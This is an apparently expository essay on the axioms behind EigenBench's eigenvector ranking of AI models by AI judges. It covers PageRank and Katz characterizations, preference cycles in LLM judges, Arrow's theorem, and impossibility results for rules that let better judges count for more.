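Proxy is the hardest of the four axioms to accept. D and E approved of P's answers, and P approved of F's and G's. Under the axiom, this affects the ranking of the other models just as if D had endorsed F and E had endorsed G. But D approved of P for being kind, not for recognising kindness in others. P might comfort people well but reward flattery when it judges other models. Chang and colleagues concede in a footnote that their premise depends on the constitution. They think kind models are probably better at judging kindness, but doubt that plainspoken models are better at judging plainspokenness.

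Passing approval along is also less useful among AI judges than on the web. No website owner has read every page, so when an owner endorses a page, that page's own endorsements supply opinions the owner lacks. In EigenBench, D compares answers from the whole pool and has its own view of F. Even if D has a low opinion of F, the eigenvector rule passes some of D's weight to F through P. One could defend this by arguing that P is the better judge, but that argument would need evidence from outside the axiom.

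#### What the theorem covers

The 2005 theorem applies to graphs where a path leads from every model to every other. It concerns only the order of the models, so it doesn't justify interpreting the size of the gap between two Elo scores. It also starts from yes-or-no endorsements, while EigenBench estimates shares. One can represent simple fractions as yes-or-no endorsements by drawing A's row of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as ten go-betweens, five of which endorse A, three B and two C. But then the case for the order depends even more on treating go-betweens as harmless.

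### From an order to exact scores

Was and Skibski's 2021 theorem covers weighted arrows and determines the scores themselves. Besides Edge Multiplication, it uses four axioms. *Locality* means that a model's score doesn't depend on parts of the graph unconnected to it. *Edge Deletion* means that removing one of u's arrows doesn't affect models that no path from u can reach. Neither has any effect in EigenBench, where every judge gives every model a positive share, so the other two axioms are the important ones.

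*Cycle* requires that if A endorses only B, B only C and C only A, all with the same strength, they score equally. *Node Combination* requires that if two models are merged into one whose outgoing approval is the average of theirs, weighted by their scores, the merged model gets the sum of their scores and every other model's score stays the same. If we merge B and C in the three-model example, the merged model gives A (7 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.2)/13 = 4/13 of its approval. The resulting scores are 8/21 for A and 13/21 for the merged model, as the axiom requires.

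The proof turns any trust matrix made of fractions into one large ring, using the rotating judgeship, in which each judge appoints the next. For the three-model example, we can write a schedule of 105 rounds in which A judges 40 times, B 35 and C 30. A appoints itself 20 times, B 12 times and C 8 times, which matches A's row of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the appointments by B and C match their rows too. Each model is appointed exactly as often as it appoints, so by a theorem of Euler's, the appointments can be arranged in one closed loop.

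We can now treat each round's judge as a separate model that endorses only its successor. These 105 models form a ring, so by Cycle each has a score of 1/105. By Node Combination, merging the 40 that represent A must give A a score of 40/105, or 8/21. A further step extends the result to irrational shares.

Cycle is hard to object to, since nothing distinguishes the models in the ring. Node Combination introduces the disputed idea that kinder models are better judges of kindness. When a high-scoring judge and a low-scoring judge merge, the axiom makes the high scorer's opinion dominate the compromise. Someone who doubts that idea has no reason to combine the judges in those proportions, and can use the theorem to state their doubt precisely.

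By swapping one axiom at a time, Was and Skibski characterized a family of four rules:

| | Models in a ring score equally | An isolated model keeps a baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the proportions of a judge's approval matter | t = tT, or Katz prestige | PageRank |
| The raw amounts matter | eigenvector centrality | Katz centrality |

So in this literature's vocabulary, the rule EigenBench uses is Katz prestige.

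### What damping adds

PageRank as Google published it differs from t = tT in one respect. Each page gets a baseline score b, and only a fraction a of every page's weight passes along its links:

t_j = a Σ_i t_i T_ij + b_j.

The fraction a, often set to 0.85, is the damping factor. In the rotating judgeship with equal baselines, the current judge then picks the successor 85% of the time, and a lottery among all the models picks it the rest of the time. *PureRank* (2025) explains that damping gives every model a uniquely determined, positive score on any graph. EigenBench's matrix has only positive entries, so it doesn't need damping for this.

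The earlier theorems don't extend to damping. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (Was and Skibski, 2020) proves that six axioms single out PageRank, the damped version of eigenvector ranking, on every graph, connected or not. Two of them are Edge Deletion and Edge Multiplication. *Node Deletion* means that removing a model with no arrows doesn't change the other models' scores, and *Baseline* means that such a model scores b. Under *Node Redirect*, which resembles collapsing, two models with the same outgoing arrows can be merged into one whose score is the sum of theirs. Under *Edge Swap*, if D and E have equal scores and the same number of outgoing arrows, replacing D → F and E → G with D → G and E → F changes no scores.

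Was and Skibski start their proof with a single model. By Node Redirect, scores of isolated models add up when the models merge, so they must be proportional to the baselines. When a single arrow runs from a source to a model with no baseline of its own, the same reasoning shows that the arrow passes on a constant fraction, a, of the source's score. Edge Swap helps to show that a is below 1. They then extend the result to sources with several arrows, to graphs without cycles and finally to all graphs.

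Applied to AI judges, Edge Swap means that nothing about a judge matters except its score. If D is unusually good at detecting flattery and E is not, but they have equal scores, their endorsements are interchangeable. The same is true under the plain eigenvector rule. Unlike the plain rule, Baseline gives every model some influence on what kindness means, however badly the others rate it, and lets an evaluator who has outside reasons to trust some models give them a higher b.

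Damping also reduces the problem with the proxy axiom, because approval loses 15% of its weight at each step. But the loss is the same whether the intermediary is a good judge or a poor one.

An evaluator who accepts all six axioms must still choose a, and that choice can change the ranking. In the three-model example with equal baselines totalling 0.15, damping at 0.85 only pulls the scores closer together, to 0.371, 0.333 and 0.295. But in the earlier matrix, where the average put B second and the eigenvector rule put C second, the order depends on a. With equal baselines, B comes second for every positive a below 10/13, or about 0.77, and C comes second for every a above it.

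### Votes and victories

None of these axioms refers to what an arrow means, so the same axiom can be sensible for one kind of arrow and absurd for another. Was and Skibski give the example of tennis, where researchers have used PageRank to find the best player in history by drawing an arrow from the loser of each match to the winner. Under Edge Multiplication, multiplying the top player's defeats by 1,000 would still leave that player in first place.

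Slutzki and Volij explain why votes and victories need different rules. A web page can link to another without reducing the number of links it receives, whereas one player's win in a match is the other's loss. For tournaments they recommend the fair-bets rule, which sets scores so that each player's score times their number of losses equals the sum of the scores of the opponents they beat, counted once per win.

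In one of their examples, a beat b and d, b beat c and d, c beat a, and d beat c. The fair-bets scores for a, b, c and d are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The eigenvector rule gives 4, 3, 4 and 2, so c ties for first place despite losing two of its three matches. This makes sense if each loss is a vote for the winner, because a votes only for c, and c's own votes for b and d should not count against it.

EigenBench uses both match results and votes. When judge i prefers j's answer to k's, j has won a match that i refereed. *Paired comparisons analysis*, which compares ranking methods for tournaments by their axioms, found the Bradley–Terry model to be among the best. The share of trust that i then gives to j is a vote, so taking the eigenvector of the trust matrix avoids the tennis mistake of drawing arrows directly from losing models to winning ones.

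Slutzki and Volij's own characterization of the eigenvector rule is also relevant to choosing between that rule and a plain average. It uses only three axioms: invariance to intensity, *uniformity* and *weak additivity*. Uniformity means that if all models give and receive the same number of endorsements, they score equally. Weak additivity applies when two models in such a pool then endorse each other a few more times. If scores were proportional to the number of endorsements each model received before the change, they must still be proportional afterward.

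Suppose A, B and C each endorse the other two once, and then A and B endorse each other once more. A and B have three endorsements each and C has two, so weak additivity requires scores of 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8. The fair-bets rule scores all three equally, as if A and B had played two more matches and won one each. A plain average of the judges' shares gives 7/18, 7/18 and 4/18.

Slutzki and Volij note that this average satisfies uniformity and invariance to intensity, so weak additivity is the only one of the three axioms that rules it out. But it is hard to see why someone measuring kindness would insist on 0.375 for A in this example and reject 0.389. Weak additivity is plausible for citations, where counting is a natural starting point, but it has no evident connection to Chang and colleagues' reason for preferring the eigenvector, which is that some models are better judges than others. Evaluators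 who find that reason convincing need evidence about the judges, and the axioms listed here give other evaluators little reason to prefer the eigenvector to equal weights.

### When a reasonable list has an unreasonable result

Serrano accepts that each of Palacios-Huerta and Volij's axioms is reasonable for journals, then gives an example of what they jointly imply. Two journals cite themselves and each other about equally. A third cites almost nothing but itself, apart from one exchange of citations with the first. In the form of a trust matrix with round numbers, it looks like this:

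| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Judge B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Judge C | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |

The eigenvector rule gives each a third, so C scores as well as A and B although they barely approve of it. A plain average gives the same scores here, but the eigenvector rule is much more sensitive to small changes. If C halves its approval of A to 0.005 and gives the other 0.005 to itself, its eigenvector score rises to 1/2, while its average only rises from 0.333 to 0.335. Damping at 0.85 with equal baselines would keep C's eigenvector score at about 0.34.

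Serrano turns the example into an impossibility theorem by adding an axiom that limits the score of such a nearly isolated journal. No rule satisfies the whole list. The proof takes one line, because the original theorem had already eliminated every rule except the one that violates the new axiom. An evaluator who objects to C's score therefore has to choose at least one of the original axioms to drop.

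Excluding self-judgments would reduce C's score in the table to about 0.01, but the scores would no longer be invariant to splitting. If C entered the pool as two halves, and the other judges divided C's share between the halves, each half's approval of the other would count and their combined score would again be about a third.

A characterization is therefore more useful for showing what a rule commits an evaluator to than as a reason to adopt the rule. An evaluator who accepts every axiom on one list must accept the rule. Rejecting an axiom is less conclusive, because the evaluator may object only to its wording, and another list may single out the same rule without it. But if the evaluator objects to something the rule does, such as carrying D's weight to a model that D dislikes, no other list will remove the objection. Every axiom here concerns only the arrows, so the theorems apply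 equally whether the judges are perceptive or all mistake flattery for kindness.

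## Are AI judges consistent, and can a majority of them be?

The theorems about eigenvector ranking start from a finished trust matrix, and you can't tell from it whether a judge preferred A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. Even if no judge's preferences form such a cycle, the majority's can still form one, with most judges preferring A's answer to B's, most preferring B's to C's and most preferring C's to A's.

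### Cycles in a single judge

In their test of five small judges, which could not declare ties, Chang and colleagues counted cycles as well as order bias.

| Judge | Triples with a cycle, without → with reflections | Pairs where order decided the verdict, without → with reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11% → 6% | 42% → 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5% → 3% | 21% → 15% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 7% → 3% | 27% → 15% |
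| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15% → 5% | 45% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% → 3% | 27% → 19% |

A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of three verdicts are cycles. The two measures in the table also overlap. Chang and colleagues look for cycles in comparisons that show A before B, B before C and C before A, so a judge that always picked the first answer would produce a cycle in every triple. Order bias may therefore cause some of the cycles. EigenBench later removes this bias by turning contradictory verdicts into ties.

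Newer judges' verdicts also depend on the order of the answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, several of them released in early 2026. Among the 16 judges whose consistency they measured, the median judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped on 9% of items in MT-Bench, which records expert preferences, and on 17% in JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Asking the same question again doesn't reveal this fault. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but the first answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

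Judges do worse when the answers are similar. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare six answers that one model had written to the same question. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these hard cases. Human annotators were no better, with contradictions in 33% of pairs on complex tasks. Feng and colleagues blame "situational preference", in which a judge applies a different standard to each pair. When judges wrote a rubric first, contradictions between the two orders of presentation fell by 16%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to make the ranking consistent fell by 11%. A constitution with explicit criteria should help in the same way, but these gains are modest.

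### Noise or conflicting values?

If a judge can barely tell two answers apart, its verdict is close to a coin toss, and some cycles will arise by chance. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found evidence for this in six judges' comparisons of school texts and student essays. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest pairs of school texts and 96% of the most distant pairs. Once the researchers counted contradictory verdicts from the two orders as ties, no judge had a strict cycle. In most of the remaining violations, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. Such results can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one, though *TrustJudge* (2025) classes them as contradictions.

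In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare summaries of news articles for coherence. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles, but because each article had 56 triples, between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle. Removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible didn't consistently bring the rankings closer to human ones, which also suggests that the cycles were noise.

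Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Can LLMs Rank?* that is compatible with noise, though it seems to be evidence against it. They asked three small models to prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, and the cycle rate stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, the rate falls towards zero because each added case widens the range of urgency, so most pairs become easy to judge. But they formed their smaller sets by sampling at random from the larger ones, and a random sample has the same cycle rate on average as the whole set, whatever causes the cycles.

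A judge can also produce cycles without any noise if it weighs several values. Suppose it ranks three models on three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | A | B | C |
| Dignity | B | C | A |
| Long-term effects | C | A | B |

If the judge prefers whichever model does better on more criteria, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two criteria to one. This cycle would recur every time the judge repeated the comparisons, unlike a cycle caused by noise.

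*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models for conflicts of this kind. In one task, the models chose which of two people a runaway car should kill. If a model has a single ranking with random noise, and picks A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models violated this condition more than noise could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the question fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to kill a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

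Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five consistent orders, one of which, chosen at random, determines each choice. In most cases it predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single order did, and it did best on the moral dilemmas and on a factual task about the half-lives of isotopes. The half-life result makes it harder to interpret the orders as values, because Qwen 2.5 14B's answers were spread over the equivalent of 4.5 orders on a task that doesn't involve values. Chawla and colleagues attribute the factual cycles to confusion and the moral ones to plural values, but acknowledge that they have no independent check on what the fitted orders represent.

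A more direct test would be to ask judges for a verdict on each criterion, as EigenBench can, and see whether those verdicts predict the cycle. This works only if judges can assess each criterion separately. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four judges scored answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Most of the criteria had rank correlations above 0.93 with each other, so the five scores may all reflect one general impression.

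### What one number per model discards

EigenBench's fit removes every cycle within a judge's comparisons, because it gives each model j a single score from judge i, u_i · v_j, and the models can always be ordered by those scores. This is true however many dimensions the fit uses.

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 90% of the time. If it compares each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three models the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair. The judge's row in the trust matrix is then all thirds, the same as for a judge that sees no difference between the models. If noise caused the cycle, little information is lost. But if the judge has firm and conflicting values, a developer choosing only between A and B would want to know that the judge prefers A 90% of the time.

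Strict cycles may be rare in data pooled over many scenarios. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had AI judges compare how well models followed instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on the models compared, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and both orders of presenting the responses, no strict cycles remained among 20 models. But those models differed widely in general ability, which makes a single ranking easier to find than it might be if the judges compared kindness.

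### Consistent judges with an inconsistent majority

Suppose the three rows of criteria in the table are three judges, each with a consistent ranking. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle although no judge's do, so better judges or more comparisons wouldn't remove it. If three judges each picked one of the six possible orders at random, 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle.

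The same pattern occurs in real benchmarks. On a set of formal logic questions, *Beyond Arrow* treats accuracy, speed and brevity as three voters. GPT-4 was the most accurate, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the briefest, and the majority preferred GPT-4 to Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles among four models, but one was clearly the best, and cycles can arise more easily in larger or more varied pools.

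### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid the problem. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that every alternative has some comparable cost. Suppose at least two judges, finite in number, each rank the same three or more models, with ties allowed. No rule for combining their rankings meets all of these conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
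- *Transitive ranking*: the rule always returns a transitive ranking of all the models, possibly with ties.
- *Unanimity*: if every judge prefers j to k, then j ranks above k.
- *Independence*: the order of j and k depends only on how each judge ranks those two relative to each other.
- *No dictator*: there is no judge whose every strict preference becomes part of the final ranking, whatever the other judges prefer.

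The proof shows that the first four conditions create a dictator. Suppose some group of judges can get A ranked above B when everyone else prefers B to A. Now suppose the group ranks A above B and B above C, while everyone else ranks B above both A and C. The result puts A above B by assumption and B above C by unanimity, so it puts A above C. This holds however the outsiders compare A with C, so by independence the group can get A ranked above C whatever the outsiders think. Repeating the argument with other models shows that the group can decide the ranking of every pair.

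Next, we split such a group into two parts. Suppose one part ranks the models A, B, C, the other ranks them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B, as in the majority cycle. The whole group prefers B to C, so B ranks above C in the combined ranking. If A also ranks above C, the first part gets its way on that pair against everybody else. If not, B ranks above A, and the second part gets its way on that pair against everybody else. Either way, a smaller group gets its way on every pair. By unanimity, all the judges together are such a group, so we can start with them and keep splitting until one judge is left, who is a dictator.

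Each common rule gives up one of the conditions:

| Rule | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Transitive ranking |
| Average rank, also known as the Borda count | Independence |
| Kemeny–Young | Independence |
| Adopting one chosen judge's ranking | No dictator |

Without independence, adding a model to a ranking can change the order of the others. In *Beyond Arrow*, adding Llama 2 to a ranking of 15 models by average rank moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. The same kind of reversal occurred in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

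EigenBench's shares also contain strengths of preference, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But a plain average of the shares violates independence, as the eigenvector rule does. Suppose one judge assigns A, B and C strengths of 4, 1 and 1, another assigns them 1, 3 and 1, and neither declares ties. The average shares are 0.43 for A and 0.38 for B. If the first judge then raises C's strength to 5, the averages become 0.30 and 0.35, so B overtakes A although neither judge has changed the strengths it assigns to A and B.

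Averaging raw marks, say from 1 to 7, would avoid this because the order of A and B would depend only on their own marks. But it would assume that one judge's 5 means the same as another's, and scaling the rows to sum to 1 was meant to avoid that assumption.

### When the conflict disappears

Universal domain requires a rule to handle every combination of rankings, even those that never occur. *Beyond Arrow* drops this condition and describes three patterns under which majority voting on each pair meets all the other conditions.

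Rankings are *single-peaked* if the models can be placed on a line, such as from cautious to permissive, so that each judge has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. If an odd number of judges are ordered by their favourites, the middle judge's favourite beats any more cautious model, because the middle judge and those on the permissive side form a majority that prefers it. It beats any more permissive model for the same reason, with the sides swapped. Removing this winner and repeating the vote produces a full ranking. The rankings in the majority cycle can't be single-peaked, because each of the three models is some judge's last choice, and the middle model on a line can never come last.

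Rankings are *group-separable* if every set of two or more models can be split into two groups so that each judge ranks all of one group above all of the other. For example, some judges might prefer every model that refuses risky requests to every model that grants them, while other judges prefer the reverse. The number of judges must again be odd. Finally, rankings are *distance-restricted* to degree 1 if any two judges disagree about at most one pair of models. This condition works for odd and even numbers of judges.

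*Beyond Arrow* tested small sets of models on the knowledge benchmark MMLU, again with metrics as voters. The majority ranking was transitive in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It was transitive in every case only when all three voters were accuracy metrics, which measure almost the same thing and differ in details such as how much extra text they allow around the right answer. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the figure fell to 81%.

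### Do judgments of values fit these patterns?

The distance restriction is probably too strict. For two rankings of eight models to differ on only one pair, their Kendall correlation must be at least 0.93. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the five best judges had a kappa of 0.46 with each other. That figure measures agreement on individual verdicts. Rankings based on many verdicts would agree more, but they would have to agree much more to meet the restriction.

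Single-peaked rankings are plausible if a constitution mainly concerns one trade-off, such as the one between caution and helpfulness. The kindness constitution has eight criteria. In a pool of 37 models, Chang and colleagues found that adding dimensions improved the prediction of unseen verdicts, up to about 30 dimensions. The judges in that pool therefore differed along more than one scale, although many of the differences may be too small to affect a majority.

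Judges can also differ in two dimensions without creating a cycle. Chang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the personas of 20 historical figures and fitted two-dimensional lenses to their judgments of kindness. The lenses all pointed into the same quarter of the plane, ranging from those of secular figures such as Richard Feynman to that of Pope Francis. If we order these judges by the direction of their lenses, their preference between any two models can switch only once. Any majority must therefore include the judges in the middle, and since their fitted preferences are consistent, the majority's are too. The lenses Chang and colleagues fitted for seven human volunteers pointed in such varied directions that their average was close to zero. They probably don't fit into even half of the plane, so this argument doesn't rule out cycles in a human majority's preferences.

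A consistent majority of AI judges may therefore reflect a narrow range of views. Chawla and colleagues found that about 59% of human choices in the car dilemmas fitted an order that protects children and pregnant women, while 26% fitted one that protects doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had only the first order. A panel of similar models would have no cycles but would leave out the minority's view. AI judges can also share mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes on whether one sentence follows from another.

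An evaluator can check the majority's preferences directly instead of assuming any of these patterns. If the preferences contain a cycle, *Beyond Arrow* recommends looking for a model that beats every other and, if there is none, reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. In a test on 80 datasets from the OpenML collection, only four fitted one of the three patterns, but 40 had a transitive majority ranking. Another 21 had a single model that beat all the others, and in 18 of the remaining 19, that group was smaller than the full set of models.

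## Can better judges count for more without other models changing the order?

A majority vote counts every judge equally. Endorsement transitivity requires an endorsement from a high-ranked model to count for more than one from a low-ranked model, which conflicts with Arrow's version of independence. Suppose D endorses only A, E endorses only B, and A and B have no other endorsers. If F endorses D and nobody endorses E, then D must rank above E, so A must rank above B. If F moves its endorsement from D to E, then B must rank above A, even though no judgment of A or B has changed.

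So if better judges are to count for more, judgments about other models must sometimes change the order. Ranked independence, a weaker requirement, lets them do so only by changing how the endorsers rank. Altman and Tennenholtz proved in 2008 that no rule can meet even this requirement while counting better judges for more.

### The two axioms

Suppose each endorser of model j can be paired with a different endorser of model k that ranks at least as high. Under endorsement transitivity, k then ranks at least as high as j, and strictly higher if any of k's endorsers outranks its partner or has no partner. The weak form applies only if the two endorsers in each pair have endorsed the same number of models.

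The axiom can settle an order even when the endorsements run in a circle. Suppose A endorses B, B endorses C, C endorses A, and D also endorses A. If B ranked at least as high as A, then C would rank at least as high as B, because C's only endorser is B and B's only endorser is A. But then A would rank above B, because A would have an endorser, C, at least as good as B's only endorser, and D as well. This is a contradiction, so A ranks above B. That puts B above C, and D comes last because nobody endorses it.

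Many comparisons remain open, such as one between a model with two low-ranked endorsers and a model with a single high-ranked one. If we number the endorsers' ranks from the lowest up, this comparison is (1, 1) against (2). *Reputation Systems* (Tennenholtz, 2004) mentions the view that many less important supporters should outweigh one supporter, even the most important one. Ranked independence doesn't settle this, but it requires the rule to decide every comparison of (1, 1) against (2) the same way, regardless of who the endorsers are or how far apart their scores are.

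A rule can satisfy either axiom alone. Ranking all models equally satisfies ranked independence. Tennenholtz gave a procedure for strong transitivity that first ranks models by their number of endorsers and then refines the order until it satisfies the axiom.

### Why no rule satisfies both

The proof needs only two graphs, each with five models:

| | Graph 1 | Graph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ and A₂ each endorse | B, D | B, C, D |
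| B endorses | A₁, A₂ | A₁, A₂, C |
| C endorses | A₁, A₂ | A₁, A₂, D |
| D endorses | nobody | nobody |

D is there only to make every endorser endorse the same number of models (two in Graph 1 and three in Graph 2), so that the weak form of transitivity applies. In both graphs, A₁ and A₂ tie by ranked independence because they have the same endorsers, B and C.

In Graph 1, nobody endorses C, so it ranks below A₁ and B. Suppose B ranked no higher than A₁. A₁'s endorsers are C and B, and B's endorsers are A₁ and A₂. We could pair C with A₁, which ranks above it, and B with A₂, which would rank at least as high as B. Transitivity would then put B above A₁, which contradicts the assumption. So the order must be B, then A₁ and A₂, then C.

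In Graph 2, C ranks above B because it has both of B's endorsers and B itself. C also ranks above A₁. If it didn't, we could pair A₁'s endorsers, B and C, with two of C's endorsers, B and A₁. C would still have A₂ as an extra endorser, so it would have to rank above A₁, which is a contradiction. Finally, A₁ ranks above B. If B ranked at least as high as A₁, we could pair B's endorsers, A₁ and A₂, with A₁'s endorsers, B and C. Since C outranks A₂, this would put A₁ above B, again a contradiction. So the order must be C, then A₁ and A₂, then B.

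In both graphs, one of A₁'s endorsers ranks above the two As and the other ranks below them, while B's endorsers are the two As. The endorsers' ranks are therefore (1, 3) for A₁ and (2, 2) for B. Transitivity requires B to rank above A₁ in Graph 1 and below A₁ in Graph 2, but ranked independence requires the same order in both.

Eigenvector scoring breaks ranked independence. To calculate the scores, we can connect each graph by adding a model E that endorses all the others and receives an endorsement from each of them. The scores are then in these proportions:

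| | A₁ and A₂, each | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 with E | 15 | 17 | 7 | 17 | 35 |
| Graph 2 with E | 50 | 48 | 60 | 63 | 115 |

The rule puts B above A₁ in Graph 1 and below it in Graph 2, as weak transitivity requires, because it uses the sizes of the gaps and not just the order. In Graph 1, C is 8 below the As and B is only 2 above them, so B and C together have less weight to pass on than the two As. In Graph 2, C is 10 above the As and B is only 2 below them, so B and C together have more. In EigenBench every judge gives every model at least a small share, but this doesn't avoid the problem. Eigenvector scores change gradually with the shares, so replacing each missing endorsement with a tiny share wouldn't change either order.

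Each judge here either endorses a model or doesn't. Altman and Tennenholtz chose this restriction because Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to such two-level judgments, so the conflict must come from the judges also being candidates. An earlier version of the work, *On the Axiomatic Foundations of Ranking Systems*, concludes that every reasonable rule must use numerical values or take the whole graph into account. A rule that counts better judges for more must therefore depend on the size of scores or on distant parts of the graph.

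### Which restrictions help?

With three models or fewer, a rule can satisfy both ranked independence and the strong form of transitivity. With five or more, the proof above shows that no rule can combine ranked independence with even the weak form. The same argument without D rules out the strong form for four models.

Requiring the graph to be strongly connected doesn't remove the conflict, which remains when E is added. Limiting each judge to one endorsement, as when a judge names the best answer, doesn't remove it either. The proof for this case uses three graphs. In one, X₁, X₂ and B endorse A, and A endorses B. A must rank above B, so endorsers ranked (1, 1, 2) must beat an endorser ranked (3). Another, with five models, shows that endorsers ranked (2, 3) must beat endorsers ranked (1, 4). The third, with 15 models, contains both comparisons, arranged so that a rule that decides them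 as required violates transitivity.

The same three graphs also cover markets where buyers rate only sellers and sellers rate only buyers. An evaluator therefore couldn't avoid the conflict by splitting the models into two groups and having each group judge the other.

What does help is to require strict differences less often. Under a weaker axiom that Altman and Tennenholtz call strong quasi-transitivity, k must still rank at least as high as j if its endorsers are at least as good. But it need rank strictly higher only if every endorser of j has a partner that outranks it. Some rules satisfy this axiom and ranked independence together. One of them, a version of *recursive in-degree*, ranks models by their number of endorsers and breaks ties by comparing their highest-ranked endorsers. In a pool of n models, the value of a model with at least one endorser is

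value = (number of endorsers + highest value among the endorsers) / (n + 1),

and a model without endorsers has a value of zero. Dividing by n + 1 keeps every value below 1, so a better endorser can never make up for having one endorser fewer.

In Graph 1, this rule gives A₁, A₂, B and D a value of 0.4 each, because all four have two endorsers and their best endorsers tie. In Graph 2, it gives A₁ 0.43 and B 0.40. The rule avoids the contradiction by producing a tie in Graph 1, where the original axiom required B to win.

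For judging values, this is a poor way to give better judges more weight. The quality of the judges matters only when models have the same number of endorsers, and then only each model's best endorser counts. A model endorsed by the top-ranked judge and nine judges at the bottom would beat a model endorsed by ten judges all ranked just below the top.

### Counting endorsements

If better judges need not count for more, a much simpler rule called *approval voting* satisfies ranked independence. It ranks each model by how many judges endorse it. Altman and Tennenholtz proved that this is the only rule that satisfies ranked independence, *positive response* and electoral anonymity. Positive response means that if k ranks at least as high as j and then gains an endorsement, k must rank strictly above j. Electoral anonymity means that it doesn't matter who cast which ballot.

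To see why, suppose A and B have endorsers of various ranks, and we add a double for each endorser, with no endorsements given or received. If every endorser then swaps ballots with its double, anonymity requires the order of A and B to stay the same. But their endorsers are now the doubles, which all tie at the bottom because nobody endorses them. Only the number of endorsers can then distinguish A from B, so by positive response the model with more endorsers ranks higher. Ranked independence extends this result to every graph in which the original pattern occurs.

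The theorem still holds if we replace anonymity with neutrality or with Arrow's version of independence. Positive response, anonymity, neutrality and Arrow's independence also single out approval voting, even without ranked independence. So if an evaluator no longer thinks a judge's own standing should matter, several lists of axioms lead to plain counting.

Averaging the columns of a trust matrix also weights judges equally, but each row has a fixed total, so a judge that gives trust to a new candidate has less left for the others. Under approval voting, a judge can endorse any number of models, so endorsing a new candidate takes nothing from the rest. But the evaluator has to decide how good an answer must be to earn an endorsement, and a judge that endorses both A and B can't show that it rates A slightly higher.

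### When some pairs never meet

The evidence behind an endorsement can cause a similar conflict. If an evaluator samples comparisons at random, a judge may compare A with B and B with C but never A with C. Chess tournaments have the same problem, because players who face weaker opponents can score points more easily.

*An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2016) studies two axioms for this situation. *Independence of irrelevant matches* means that a match between C and D can't change the order of A and B. *Self-consistency* means that two players with equally good results against equally strong opponents rank equally, and that better results or stronger opponents put a player strictly higher. The ranking itself determines which opponents are strong, so self-consistency resembles endorsement transitivity.

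Suppose A, B, C and D stand in a ring in that order, and each plays only its two neighbours. Every match is a draw, except that D beats C. A ranks above C because both drew with B, but A drew with D while C lost to D. D ranks above B because both drew with A, but D beat C while B only drew with C. If B ranked at least as high as A, the order would be D, B, A, C, possibly with B and A tied. But A drew with D and B, while B drew with A and C, so A would have drawn with stronger opponents and would have to rank above B. This contradicts the assumption, so A ranks above B.

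If C beats D instead, the same argument with the roles reversed puts B above A. Only the match between C and D has changed, so no method satisfies both axioms.

Here, unlike in the theorem about endorsements, the evaluator can remove the conflict by collecting different data. Csató shows that counting wins minus losses satisfies both axioms in a round-robin, where every pair meets equally often. A Bradley–Terry fit to a single judge's verdicts also satisfies them, because in a round-robin it ranks the models the same way. If a full round-robin requires too many matches, a partly balanced schedule still helps. Under the least-squares method, which chooses scores whose differences best fit the results, matches between newcomers can't change the order of the old models if every old model meets each newcomer equally often.

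Csató considers self-consistency harder to reject than independence, and quotes *Paired comparisons analysis*, which calls independence "a property one would rather not have" when players face different opponents. This seems right for the ring, because A's draw with D is better evidence of A's strength if D is strong, and the match between C and D helps show whether D is strong.

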